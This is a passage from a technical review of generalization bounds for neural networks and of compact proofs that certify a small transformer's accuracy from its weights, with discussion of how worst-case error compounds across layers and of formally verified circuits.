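Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two classes, with labels +1 and −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and a very large number of noise coordinates, which are random. After one training step, the noise part of the weights is the sum of all the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier then behaves as follows:

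- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the right answer. The noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.
- On a training input, the signal again contributes 4, and the input's own noise vector contributes about 32 more.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32, so the answer is wrong.

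The reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform margin may ignore a share $\delta$ of all datasets, but for $\delta$ below one quarter, more than half of the datasets remain along with their reversed versions. The margin therefore has to cover a classifier that has almost no true error but misclassifies every point in the dataset, so the margin must be close to 100 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of slightly different sizes.

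Deleting the noise part of the weights gives a simple classifier with a low test error and a non-vacuous bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. They suspect that compression and added noise similarly remove the complicated part of real networks, leaving a simpler network that is easier to certify. Someone could still certify the original by counting how often the two classifiers disagree on fresh inputs, but this requires held-out data.

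Gastpar and colleagues prove a broader limit. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. Suppose an architecture can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, at most half of them are in the training set, and a trained network fits its training labels perfectly. The algorithm may always output this network when it fits, and the network may happen to be exactly right for the task, in which case its error is zero. Or the algorithm may have picked at random among all the functions that fit, in which case the network is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, or at least a quarter of all inputs. A bound computed only from the network and the training data is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them and cannot be uniformly tight.

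Knowing the training algorithm is not always enough to give a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues show this for parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two parity functions differ on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs one is either perfect or wrong half the time. If the learner favours some parity functions and does well on them, its training data may look much the same when the correct function is one it doesn't favour. An algorithm can't both learn such tasks well and allow a tight bound for every distribution.

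Neither theorem shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) draws a similar distinction between what is needed for a problem to be learnable and what explains one algorithm's behaviour on one distribution. Gastpar and colleagues accept that someone could reject uniform tightness as a goal, since it is easy to check in practice whether a bound is tight for a given network. They recommend stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for.

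### What compression bounds can explain

Supporters of compression bounds can accept all of this. In Gastpar and colleagues' setting, a typical labelling of $d$ inputs takes about $d$ bits to describe. With $d/2$ training examples, the code-length penalty is then 83 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous on most labellings, as the theorem requires. It can be tight only when a model with a short code fits the data. The supporters' explanation is that real images and text have patterns that short codes can express, and that trained networks find them.

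Dziugaite and Roy give the main argument for requiring bounds to be numerically non-vacuous: "Logically, in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds." Many researchers had thought that bounds based on the size of the weights explained generalization at least roughly. When Dziugaite and Roy computed such bounds for real networks, the results were vacuous, so the bounds did not show that small weights alone are enough for generalization. Their own bound shows that a large region of weights with low average training error is enough for better-than-chance performance, provided the region isn't too far from the initial weights.

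Explanation is then a matter of degree. Dziugaite and Roy's randomised network has an error of 3.4%, 46.6 points better than guessing. Their upper bound of 16.1% accounts for 33.9 of those points, nearly three quarters. On ImageNet, the 2022 compression bound by Lotfi and colleagues accounts for about 6 of roughly 30 points, though the paper's title says such bounds can explain generalization.

Even a tight bound leaves two gaps. First, the certified network differs from the one people use. Dziugaite and Roy narrow this gap a little by reporting that, with true labels, the original network lies near the centre of the region they certify. Second, the theorem assumes a network that has the required property and doesn't explain why training produces such networks, a question Dziugaite and Roy leave open. That question matters because larger networks often generalize better but get worse compression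 bounds, so the code length that researchers can achieve may not determine the error.

### Regret as a predictor

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, report a much closer match between a code length and the generalization gap. They encode the training labels block by block with a prequential code, then subtract from its length what the finished model would need for the same labels, much as Finzi and colleagues did for text. They call the difference the regret:

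$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\ell_i^{\text{before}}-\ell_i^{\text{after}}\right).$$

Here $\ell_i^{\text{before}}$ is the model's log-loss on example $i$ before it trained on that example, and $\ell_i^{\text{after}}$ is the finished model's log-loss on the same example. Across 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, for both log-loss and error rate. It put about 84% of pairs in the right order. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The regret also correlated strongly with the gap for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, apart from three that had barely learned their training data.

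The formula suggests a simple reason for the correlation. The first loss is measured on examples new to the model and the second on examples it has trained on, so $R/m$ is itself an average generalization gap over models trained on less data. The regret is a useful signal and, as Yang, Shi and colleagues point out, needs no extra data. But each block serves as a held-out test before the model trains on it, so the correlation mostly shows that networks with a large gap early in training also have one at the end.

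They also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights, under a condition that they can't check directly. From this they derive a bound on test error, but it is vacuous for every network, even though the regret is an excellent predictor. The theorem concerns $m+n$ examples, split at random into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing, and the code has to record which split occurred. This gives each split a share of $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, which $\delta$ and the regret reduce further. The theorem excludes an outcome only if its probability under a random split is below the final share. If a model is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, that probability is exactly $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, so the theorem never excludes it. The bound on test error is therefore 100% even when the regret is zero, and the same is true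 of their version for randomised training.

### Changing the suspected cause

An experiment that changes a property can show whether it causes good generalization, which correlations can't. Göring and colleagues tried this with class geometry, meaning how closely a network groups pictures of the same class in its internal representations. They trained six-layer networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and added a penalty that pushes the representations of same-class training pictures apart. The penalty doesn't directly constrain the network's answers. Training accuracy stayed near 100% for all four types of network, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

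The labels were correct throughout, so this result goes further than the random-label experiments. It shows that these networks can memorise data even when it has a learnable pattern, and that interfering with how they group the training pictures is enough to make them do so. This is better evidence of a cause than any correlation across networks that differ in many ways at once.

It is less clear that class geometry is the mechanism. The penalty applies at every hidden layer and discourages the network from using any feature that pictures of a class share, so it may damage more than the grouping. Göring and colleagues measure the geometry by the nearest-neighbour decoder's error on held-out pictures. That error is already a measure of generalization, so it is not surprising that it rose as test accuracy fell. The experiment also only makes the grouping worse. The case would be stronger if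 it included a change that improves the grouping of training pictures and thereby lowers the test error. Göring and colleagues leave open how ordinary training groups the pictures so well.

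## Proving a bound from the weights of a small transformer

Training-data bounds depend on how briefly a network's weights can be described, regardless of what those weights do. Gross and colleagues worked out how a small network computes its answers and used this to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Their proof is compact, meaning that checking it takes much less computation than running the model on every possible input. For their main networks, they could compare each proved bound with the exact accuracy.

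### The theorem and its two parts

A compact proof gives a deductive bound, which needs only the weights and an explicit input distribution. A program $C$ calculates the bound from the weights, and a general argument shows that for every model $M'$ with the same architecture,

$$C(M')\le \mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\,[f(t,M'(t))].$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the right-hand side is the true accuracy. The general argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the whole proof by the number of operations needed to run $C$ on the trained network.

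Researchers use their explanation of the network to decide which calculations $C$ can skip, and the general argument then has to allow for whatever $C$ skipped. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is lower but still true.

### The network and its mechanism

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, at most 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The networks average 99.92% accuracy on all possible sequences.

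Each network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. Its main component is an attention head, which assigns each of the four positions a share of attention and averages their contributions according to those shares. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

The network is simple enough that one can multiply its weight matrices together in advance and rewrite it as three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. Leaving out some small terms that depend on position, the scores for the sequence $t_1,\dots,t_4$ are

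$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i\,O[t_i]+U[t_4],\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{A[t_4,t_i]}}{\sum_j e^{A[t_4,t_j]}}.$$

The attention table $A$ determines the shares $a_i$. Row $t$ of the output table $O$ lists what attending to the number $t$ adds to each answer's score. The direct table $U$ gives what the last number adds to each score without going through the attention head.

Gross and colleagues found the mechanism by examining the tables of one network, then checked for the same pattern in all 151. The entries of $A$ rise by about 1.24 from each number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, almost regardless of the last number in the input. In $O$, attending to a number raises that number's score the most, except for numbers up to about 6. The entries of $U$ are small. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

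For the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, virtually all the attention goes to 62. The hard cases for a proof are close ones like 30, 29, 29, 29, where only about 53% of the attention goes to 30 and whether the network is right depends on what the three 29s add to the scores.

### Pessimal ablation

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation, replacing the parts that supposedly don't matter with zeros, averages or random values and checking whether the network still performs well. This shows only that those particular replacements do no harm. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the worst values they could take. If the network still answers correctly, no possible values of those parts could have changed the answer, so the test is a proof. Conversely, a proof that skips a calculation is a pessimal ablation, because it has to allow for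 the worst result the calculation could have had.

Suppose that, for sequences whose largest number is 50, the attention head alone puts the answer 50 at least 7 points ahead of the answer 47. The direct table could change this lead by an amount that depends on the last number, so an exact check would need a separate calculation for each possible last number. The program can instead find the most that any last number could reduce the lead. If that is 3 points, 50 stays at least 4 points ahead whatever the last number is, so one check replaces dozens. If even one last number could reduce the lead by 8 points, the program has to count all these sequences as wrong, although the network may get most of them right.

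### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers. Its bound is exact and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

A shorter proof has to cover many sequences with one calculation. It can use the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst item. But it also has to account for how the network actually distributes its attention. Otherwise, the worst case would put all the attention on a wrong number, and the bound would be 0%.

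Fix the largest number $m$, the last number and a wrong answer $w$. Let $v_t$ be the amount by which attending to the number $t$ favours $w$ over $m$, and let $e^{a_t}$ be the attention weight of $t$ before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose two of the other positions contain $x$ and $y$. The attention head then gives $w$ a lead over $m$ of

$$s_{xy}=\frac{N+e^{a_x}v_x+e^{a_y}v_y}{Z+e^{a_x}+e^{a_y}},$$

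where $N$ and $Z$ come from the remaining positions. A negative lead means that $m$ is ahead. Now compare this with $s_{xx}$ and $s_{yy}$, the leads when both positions contain $x$ or both contain $y$. The numerator of $s_{xy}$ is the average of their numerators, and its denominator is the average of their denominators, so $s_{xy}$ lies between them. If the network is right in both unmixed cases, it is right in the mixed case too.

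For example, if the network is right on (20, 50, 20, 45) and (31, 50, 31, 45), it must also be right on (20, 50, 31, 45). So it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A longer version of the argument accounts for the small effects of position by assuming the worst order.

The program then counts sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 45, and two of the other three positions contain numbers below 50. If the network passes the check for 48 of the 50 possible numbers below 50, the program counts $3\times48^2=6{,}912$ sequences as right, out of $3\times50^2=7{,}500$. The other 588 all contain at least one of the two failing numbers. The network may get many of them right, but the proof can't show it, so they count as wrong.

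In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross puts the number of cases at about 1 million, compared with 16.8 million for brute force. Each case also takes much less computation, because the program calculates the tables once and reuses them. The proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here $64^3$. Its average bound over the 151 networks is 95.3%.

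The cubic proof saves far more computation on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### Sub-cubic proofs

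To run in less than cubic time, the program can check combinations of only two of the three numbers (largest, last and other) at a time, and must assume the worst case for the third. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of this proof, which differ in how they limit the amount this assumption loosens the bound.

They start with sequences in which the largest number is well above the others. In the network they examined most closely, attending to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, while attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. A number one step below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, still enough to overturn the lead. The effect falls to about 1 point for a number three steps below the largest and 0.3 for one four steps below.

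The program can therefore assume the worst case for numbers that are far enough below the largest, and give up on sequences with closer ones. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5, and the program gives up on about 6.9% of all sequences. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but it doesn't lengthen the proof, which only has to list the gaps and verify them. Proof length therefore measures the computation needed to check a proof, and finding the proof can take far more.

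**The mean-plus-difference trick.** Suppose a lead is the sum of two effects, $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, and the program needs its smallest possible value but can vary only two of the variables at a time. Let each variable take two values, with these effects:

| | $y=1$ | $y=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x,y)$ for the two values of $x$ | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| $g(y,z)$ for the two values of $z$ | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |

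The smallest possible sum is 10. Adding the separate minimums gives $0+0=0$, because this takes $f$ at $y=2$ and $g$ at $y=1$, which can't happen together. The trick replaces $f$ by its average over $x$, which is 10.5 for $y=1$ and 0.5 for $y=2$. The smallest sum of this average and $g$ is 10.5, and $f$ is never more than 0.5 below its average. The bound is therefore $10.5-0.5=10$, which is exact. In general,

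$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\;\ge\;\min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)]+\min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)].$$

This is valid for any $f$ and $g$, but it helps only if $f$ depends mainly on $y$. We use an explanation of the network to choose where to apply it. For instance, attention hardly depends on the last number, so averaging over it weakens the bound only slightly.

The shortest proofs use a low-rank approximation of the attention table to avoid multiplying the large matrices needed to calculate it in full. The table is nearly rank one, so each of its 4,096 entries is close to the product of one of 64 row values and one of 64 column values. Singular values measure how much each component of this form contributes to the table. The first is about 7,800 and the second about 13. In the first component, the row values are almost constant and the column values rise steadily, so larger numbers get more attention.

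The program calculates this layer exactly and needs a worst-case limit on the rest. If the largest singular value of the rest is $\sigma$, two entries in the same row can differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Another method, the max row-diff trick, adds up the largest difference that each of the network's 32 internal coordinates could make. The same methods apply to the direct table. For the output table, Gross and colleagues found no approximation that took less computation and preserved a good bound, so every version calculates it in full. They suspect this is because they don't understand how the weights produce the copying.

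### The results

The table gives average bounds over the 151 networks, with operation counts and unexplained dimensions (explained below) rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | about 70% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean-plus-difference | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
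| Low-rank attention table | 66% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank direct table | 63% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank direct table, singular values only | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Cheapest method for attention and direct tables | 28% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

Gross and colleagues revised their paper several times in 2024. An earlier version had higher bounds (98.5% for the cubic proof and 83% for the sub-cubic one) and gave $2^{40}$ as the number of operations for brute force.

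The bound of 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 of 16.8 million sequences, probably those with four equal numbers, which the program checks separately. The bound is vacuous compared with a uniform guess, which is right 1.6% of the time. The network and its explanation are the same as in the row above, and the only change is a cruder inequality for the leftover part. Similarly, removing the mean-plus-difference trick halves the sub-cubic bound. A low bound may therefore reflect weak mathematics as much as a poor explanation.

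All the other bounds beat the 6.1% accuracy of always answering 63, but some simple rules do much better. Repeating the last number is right 25.8% of the time, only slightly below the 28% bound. Giving the largest of the first three numbers is right 75.8% of the time, so the sub-cubic bound of 70% doesn't show that the network uses all four numbers, whereas the cubic bound does.

The proofs have two gaps. The inequalities assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Gross and colleagues leave this difference to future work and expect existing methods to handle it. They also give the general argument in detail for the cubic proof but only sketch it for the sub-cubic ones.

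### Length against tightness

A bound from weights has to be judged by both its tightness and the length of its proof. Tightness alone isn't enough because brute force always gives the exact accuracy, and proof length alone isn't enough because showing that accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation. Gross describes the aim as finding the shortest proof of a given bound or, equivalently, the best bound for a given proof length.

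The trivial value therefore depends on how much computation the proof uses. One efficient run of this network takes roughly 25,000 operations. (The table's brute-force figure works out at 8 million per run, probably because it includes much repeated work.) The $2^{25}$ operations of the cubic proof are enough for about 1,300 such runs. Checking 1,300 sequences and counting the rest as wrong would prove an accuracy of only 0.008%, while the cubic proof gets 95.3% from the same amount of work.

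A random test would give an even tighter bound. If the network made one mistake on 1,300 randomly chosen sequences, the exact binomial limit would put its accuracy at 99.6% or more, at 95% confidence. But the proof has no failure probability, and it identifies groups of sequences that the network certainly gets right. Someone who expects a different mix of sequences can reweight the groups without a new proof, though if that mix consists mainly of close calls, a sub-cubic proof may guarantee almost nothing.

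The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, also judges the proofs by length and tightness together. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls the project a clear demonstration that shorter proofs better explain why the network is accurate. But ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, where worst-case errors build up from part to part. It has produced an estimate for the same network that is closer to the true accuracy but carries no guarantee.

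### Whether shorter proofs need more understanding

Gross and colleagues use "unexplained dimensionality" to measure how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. The brute-force proof leaves 64 scores unexplained for each of the $2^{24}$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ values in all. The cubic proof treats the network as three tables of 4,096 entries each and two small tables for position, which total 12,800 values, or about $2^{14}$.

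Shorter proofs generally leave fewer unexplained dimensions, as Gross and colleagues expected, but nearly all of the drop is between the brute-force proof and the cubic proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the number varies only between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$, and the proof with a low-rank attention table has fewer unexplained dimensions than the basic sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations. The networks are too small to show much difference, because low-rank methods save the most when there are far more possible tokens than internal coordinates, and these networks have 64 possible tokens and 32 internal coordinates. The cubic proof's description also uses 12,800 values, more than the network's 8,300 weights, so it is short only compared with a full list of inputs and outputs.

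*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, with the bound measuring accuracy and the proof's length measuring simplicity. It adds that non-vacuous bounds generally require such explanations. The results for four numbers only partly support this. The cubic proof relies mostly on the architecture, since its averaging argument holds for any network of this type, and uses little of the mechanism beyond the small effect of position. Its bound is high because the network attends to the largest number, but writing the proof did not require knowing this. Knowledge of the mechanism matters for the sub-cubic proofs, which are 16 times shorter and give bounds about 25 percentage points lower.

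The proofs also show that the direct table depends little on the last number, since replacing each of its rows with the average row hardly changes the bound. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Faithfulness and tightness

For a bound to measure the quality of an explanation, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound at the same proof length. Gross and colleagues tested this with the rank-one description of the attention table. They measured its faithfulness by the ratio of the first singular value to the second, which averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130 across the 151 networks. For the method that bounds the rest of the table by its largest singular value, a linear fit on this ratio explains 41% of the variance in tightness. A ratio one standard deviation higher is associated with a bound about 2.6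 percentage points higher.

This was the clearest trend among the methods compared. With 5, 10 and 20 numbers per sequence, the same method gave $R^2$ values of 0.37, 0.23 and 0.22. Part of the relationship is also built into the calculation. Once the program has removed the first layer, the largest singular value of the rest is the second singular value of the whole table. A network with a larger second singular value therefore gets a larger error allowance and, other things being equal, a lower bound.

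Within each group of proof strategies, the proofs that use more understanding have better bounds, but across all the strategies together they have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and shortening a proof loosens its bound unless the explanation captures the network perfectly.

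The 151 networks all use much the same mechanism, so these comparisons show only how the bound changes as one correct explanation fits more or less closely. A stronger test would include networks that reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms, and check whether each network's correct explanation gives a clearly better bound than another network's explanation does.

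## Why proofs from weights loosen as networks grow

The max-of-four networks have a single layer, while language models have dozens, each working on the output of the one before. A proof that simplifies every layer has to allow for errors that grow from layer to layer, and the worst-case error can grow far faster than the error seen in practice.

### How worst-case error compounds

Suppose a proof replaces each layer with a simpler version whose output is off by at most $e$. The next layer then receives a slightly wrong input and may enlarge the error. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which a layer can increase the distance between two inputs, known as its Lipschitz constant. The error after layer $l$ is then at most

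$$\varepsilon_l=K\varepsilon_{l-1}+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_L=e\,(1+K+\dots+K^{L-1})=e\,\frac{K^L-1}{K-1}$$

for a network of $L$ layers, when $K$ is not exactly 1. The table gives this total as a multiple of $e$.

| Stretching factor $K$ | 2 layers | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 21 | 960 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 257 | 570 million |
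| 2 | 3 | 4,095 | 280 trillion |

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48. If each layer can increase the error it receives by half, a proof about the largest version can keep the total error below 5 points only if it describes every layer to within a hundred-millionth of a point.

A factor below 1 would solve the problem, but it is hard to prove one for a transformer. Each layer adds its output to its input, in a running total called the residual stream. Even if the added part shrinks distances to a tenth of their size, the simplest argument only shows that the full layer stretches them by at most 1.1. Over 48 layers, that gives a bound of about 97 times $e$.

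In practice, the total error is usually much smaller than in the worst case. If $K$ were 1 and the 48 errors pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel and add up to about $7e$ instead of $48e$. But a proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors aren't aligned.

### Four matrices in one layer

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem within a single layer. The attention table of a max-of-four network is the product of four matrices, and some of their shorter proofs avoid multiplying these out. They removed the leading components of each matrix, which take little compute to multiply exactly, leaving a product of four remainders that look like noise. The proof must bound how much two entries in the same row of this product can differ, because these differences determine which number gets more attention.

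For the network they examined most closely, the true maximum of the leftover is 1.85. On the same scale, each number's attention score is about 7 points above that of the number just below it, so the leftover is at most about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers. The table shows what they could prove by different methods.

| Method | Proved limit | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
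|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out three, then use the max row-diff trick | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But the product of the matrices stretches vectors by at most 7.6. The two figures would be equal only if each matrix sent the vector it stretches most exactly along the direction the next matrix stretches most, and unrelated matrices don't line up like that. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries)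 is quicker to calculate, but it combines a matrix's stretching in all directions as if it happened in one.

An error allowance of 390 steps makes the proof useless, since the numbers only go up to 63. With an allowance of 14 steps, a proof is still possible, but the average accuracy bound falls from about 66% to about 32%. All of this looseness comes from four matrices with no nonlinear operation between them.

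The only way Gross and colleagues could show that the remainders don't line up was to multiply them out, the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research would not help, and they suggest settling for estimates of typical error instead of worst-case limits.

### Networks with one hidden layer

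The max-of-four networks also lack the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which holds a large share of the weights in an ordinary transformer. Each neuron in an MLP calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Because the ReLU sits between two matrices, one can't simply multiply them into a single table.

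*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the MLP of a small transformer that does modular addition (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Earlier researchers had described this kind of MLP only by running it on every input and listing the results. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together carry out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up its height at many points. A proof can therefore replace the sum over neurons with the known value of an integral, plus a limit on the estimation error. Calculating the resulting bound takes time proportional to the number of weights.

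Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, took on a task for which two rival explanations already existed. Their main networks combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and given any two, $x$ and $y$, the network must name the single rearrangement $x\star y$ that has the same effect as both together. It has one hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

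$$f(z\mid x,y)=b(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\right],$$

where $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ are lists of 120 weights belonging to neuron $i$. One earlier group of researchers had concluded that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Another had concluded that they sort the rearrangements into certain subsets. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. To a good approximation, the score depends only on $x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is the right answer, so the score depends only on how $z$ departs from the right answer.

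Their proof uses this symmetry as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. By symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. For each pair, limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pair as right if the lead is large enough to absorb that difference.

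As in the max-of-four proofs, a wrong explanation only lowers the bound, because step 3 compares the idealised network with the real weights.

The proof runs three times faster than trying every pair, and it guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues also turned the two earlier explanations into proofs, and neither gave a non-vacuous bound. This is a stronger test than the max-of-four comparison because it compares different explanations of the same networks. But Wu and colleagues had also proposed the explanation that succeeded, and their failure to find good proofs for the other two doesn't show that none exist. For the other 55% of networks, a bound below 95% could mean that the explanation is wrong for them or that step 3 is too loose.

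Both studies certify accuracy or error over every possible input. Errors don't compound, because no MLP receives another MLP's errors. The proofs also save only a modest amount of computation in absolute terms, since a computer can run a small network on 14,400 pairs almost instantly.

### A general recipe for deeper networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand, separately for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such a proof for any network from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe another model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers pass on, as sums of a few features from a fixed dictionary. One such feature is "the word 'was' in a description of feelings". The crosscoder uses the same list of feature strengths for every layer, so it gives an approximate account of how the whole model processes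 a piece of text.

Let $a^l$ be the model's real activations after layer $l$, let $\hat a^l$ be the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and let $f^l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes. If the reconstruction after the previous layer is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then

$$\|a^l-\hat a^l\|\le\|f^l(a^{l-1})-f^l(\hat a^{l-1})\|+\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\|\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\|.$$

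This is the recursion from the start of this section, with the fixed error $e$ replaced by a measurable quantity: the difference between the layer's output on the reconstructed input and the output the crosscoder gives. After the last layer, we add the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct answer, which is easy to calculate.

For the proof to be shorter than running the model, it must bound this difference with little computation. Because of the ReLU, one can't work out each feature's effect separately and add the effects. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Separately they would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but together they produce 1. The recipe therefore keeps only the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron and treats the others as error. Leaving out inputs of total size $s$ can change a ReLU's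 output by at most $s$, so the error here is at most 2. Multiplying each left-out contribution by the size of the neuron's output weights gives the interaction term, which measures how much that feature interferes with the dominant one.

The experiments mostly used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, and the other 70% counts as error. The bound for a single MLP layer is non-vacuous in the sense that it is still better than explaining nothing, but the bound for the whole model is vacuous. Attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between steps, do not yet have a complete treatment.

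A penalty during the crosscoder's training raises the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. However, replacing an MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction loses some of the layer's contribution to predicting text. In the second layer, the penalty that gives the 80% share halves the fraction of this contribution that survives. Even without such a strong penalty, the surviving fraction falls from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. A proof based on the reconstructions would therefore describe the later layers poorly, even if it handled every interaction perfectly.

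Some interactions are also part of how a network works. In a modular-addition network, each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component, and raising the dominant component's share above 60% breaks the reconstruction. The recipe would therefore have to keep several features per neuron, which would lengthen the proof.

Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only a given list of texts, because it needs the feature strengths for each one. It is meant to measure how much of the model the crosscoder explains. A guarantee about new text would still require a statistical bound.

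### Circuits that hold over a region

Another way to limit the growth of errors is to prove something about a small region of inputs instead of all of them. A neural network verifier, which is software that computes this kind of worst-case bound, usually passes the whole region through the network at once. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, slightly larger set. The excess builds up from layer to layer as before, but it starts smaller when the region is small.

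Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour by themselves. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and trying some examples. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most a set tolerance for every input in a small region around the chosen examples. To do this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which an existing verifier can handle.

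The experiments used small image classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and aircraft taxiing. The algorithm starts with the full network and removes one neuron or filter at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement. The resulting circuits therefore hold throughout the region in 100% of cases. Circuits found by testing examples did so in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, although they were nearly as large. For everyday objects, the tested circuits averaged 16.5 filters and the proved ones 19.2. Searching by testing took less than a second on average, compared with 3 to 50 minutes for searching with proofs.

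Another of their guarantees is close to pessimal ablation. It keeps the input fixed and lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could take for some input in a region. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases. Allowing only reachable values makes the test milder than a proof that allows any value, which helps keep it from becoming vacuous.

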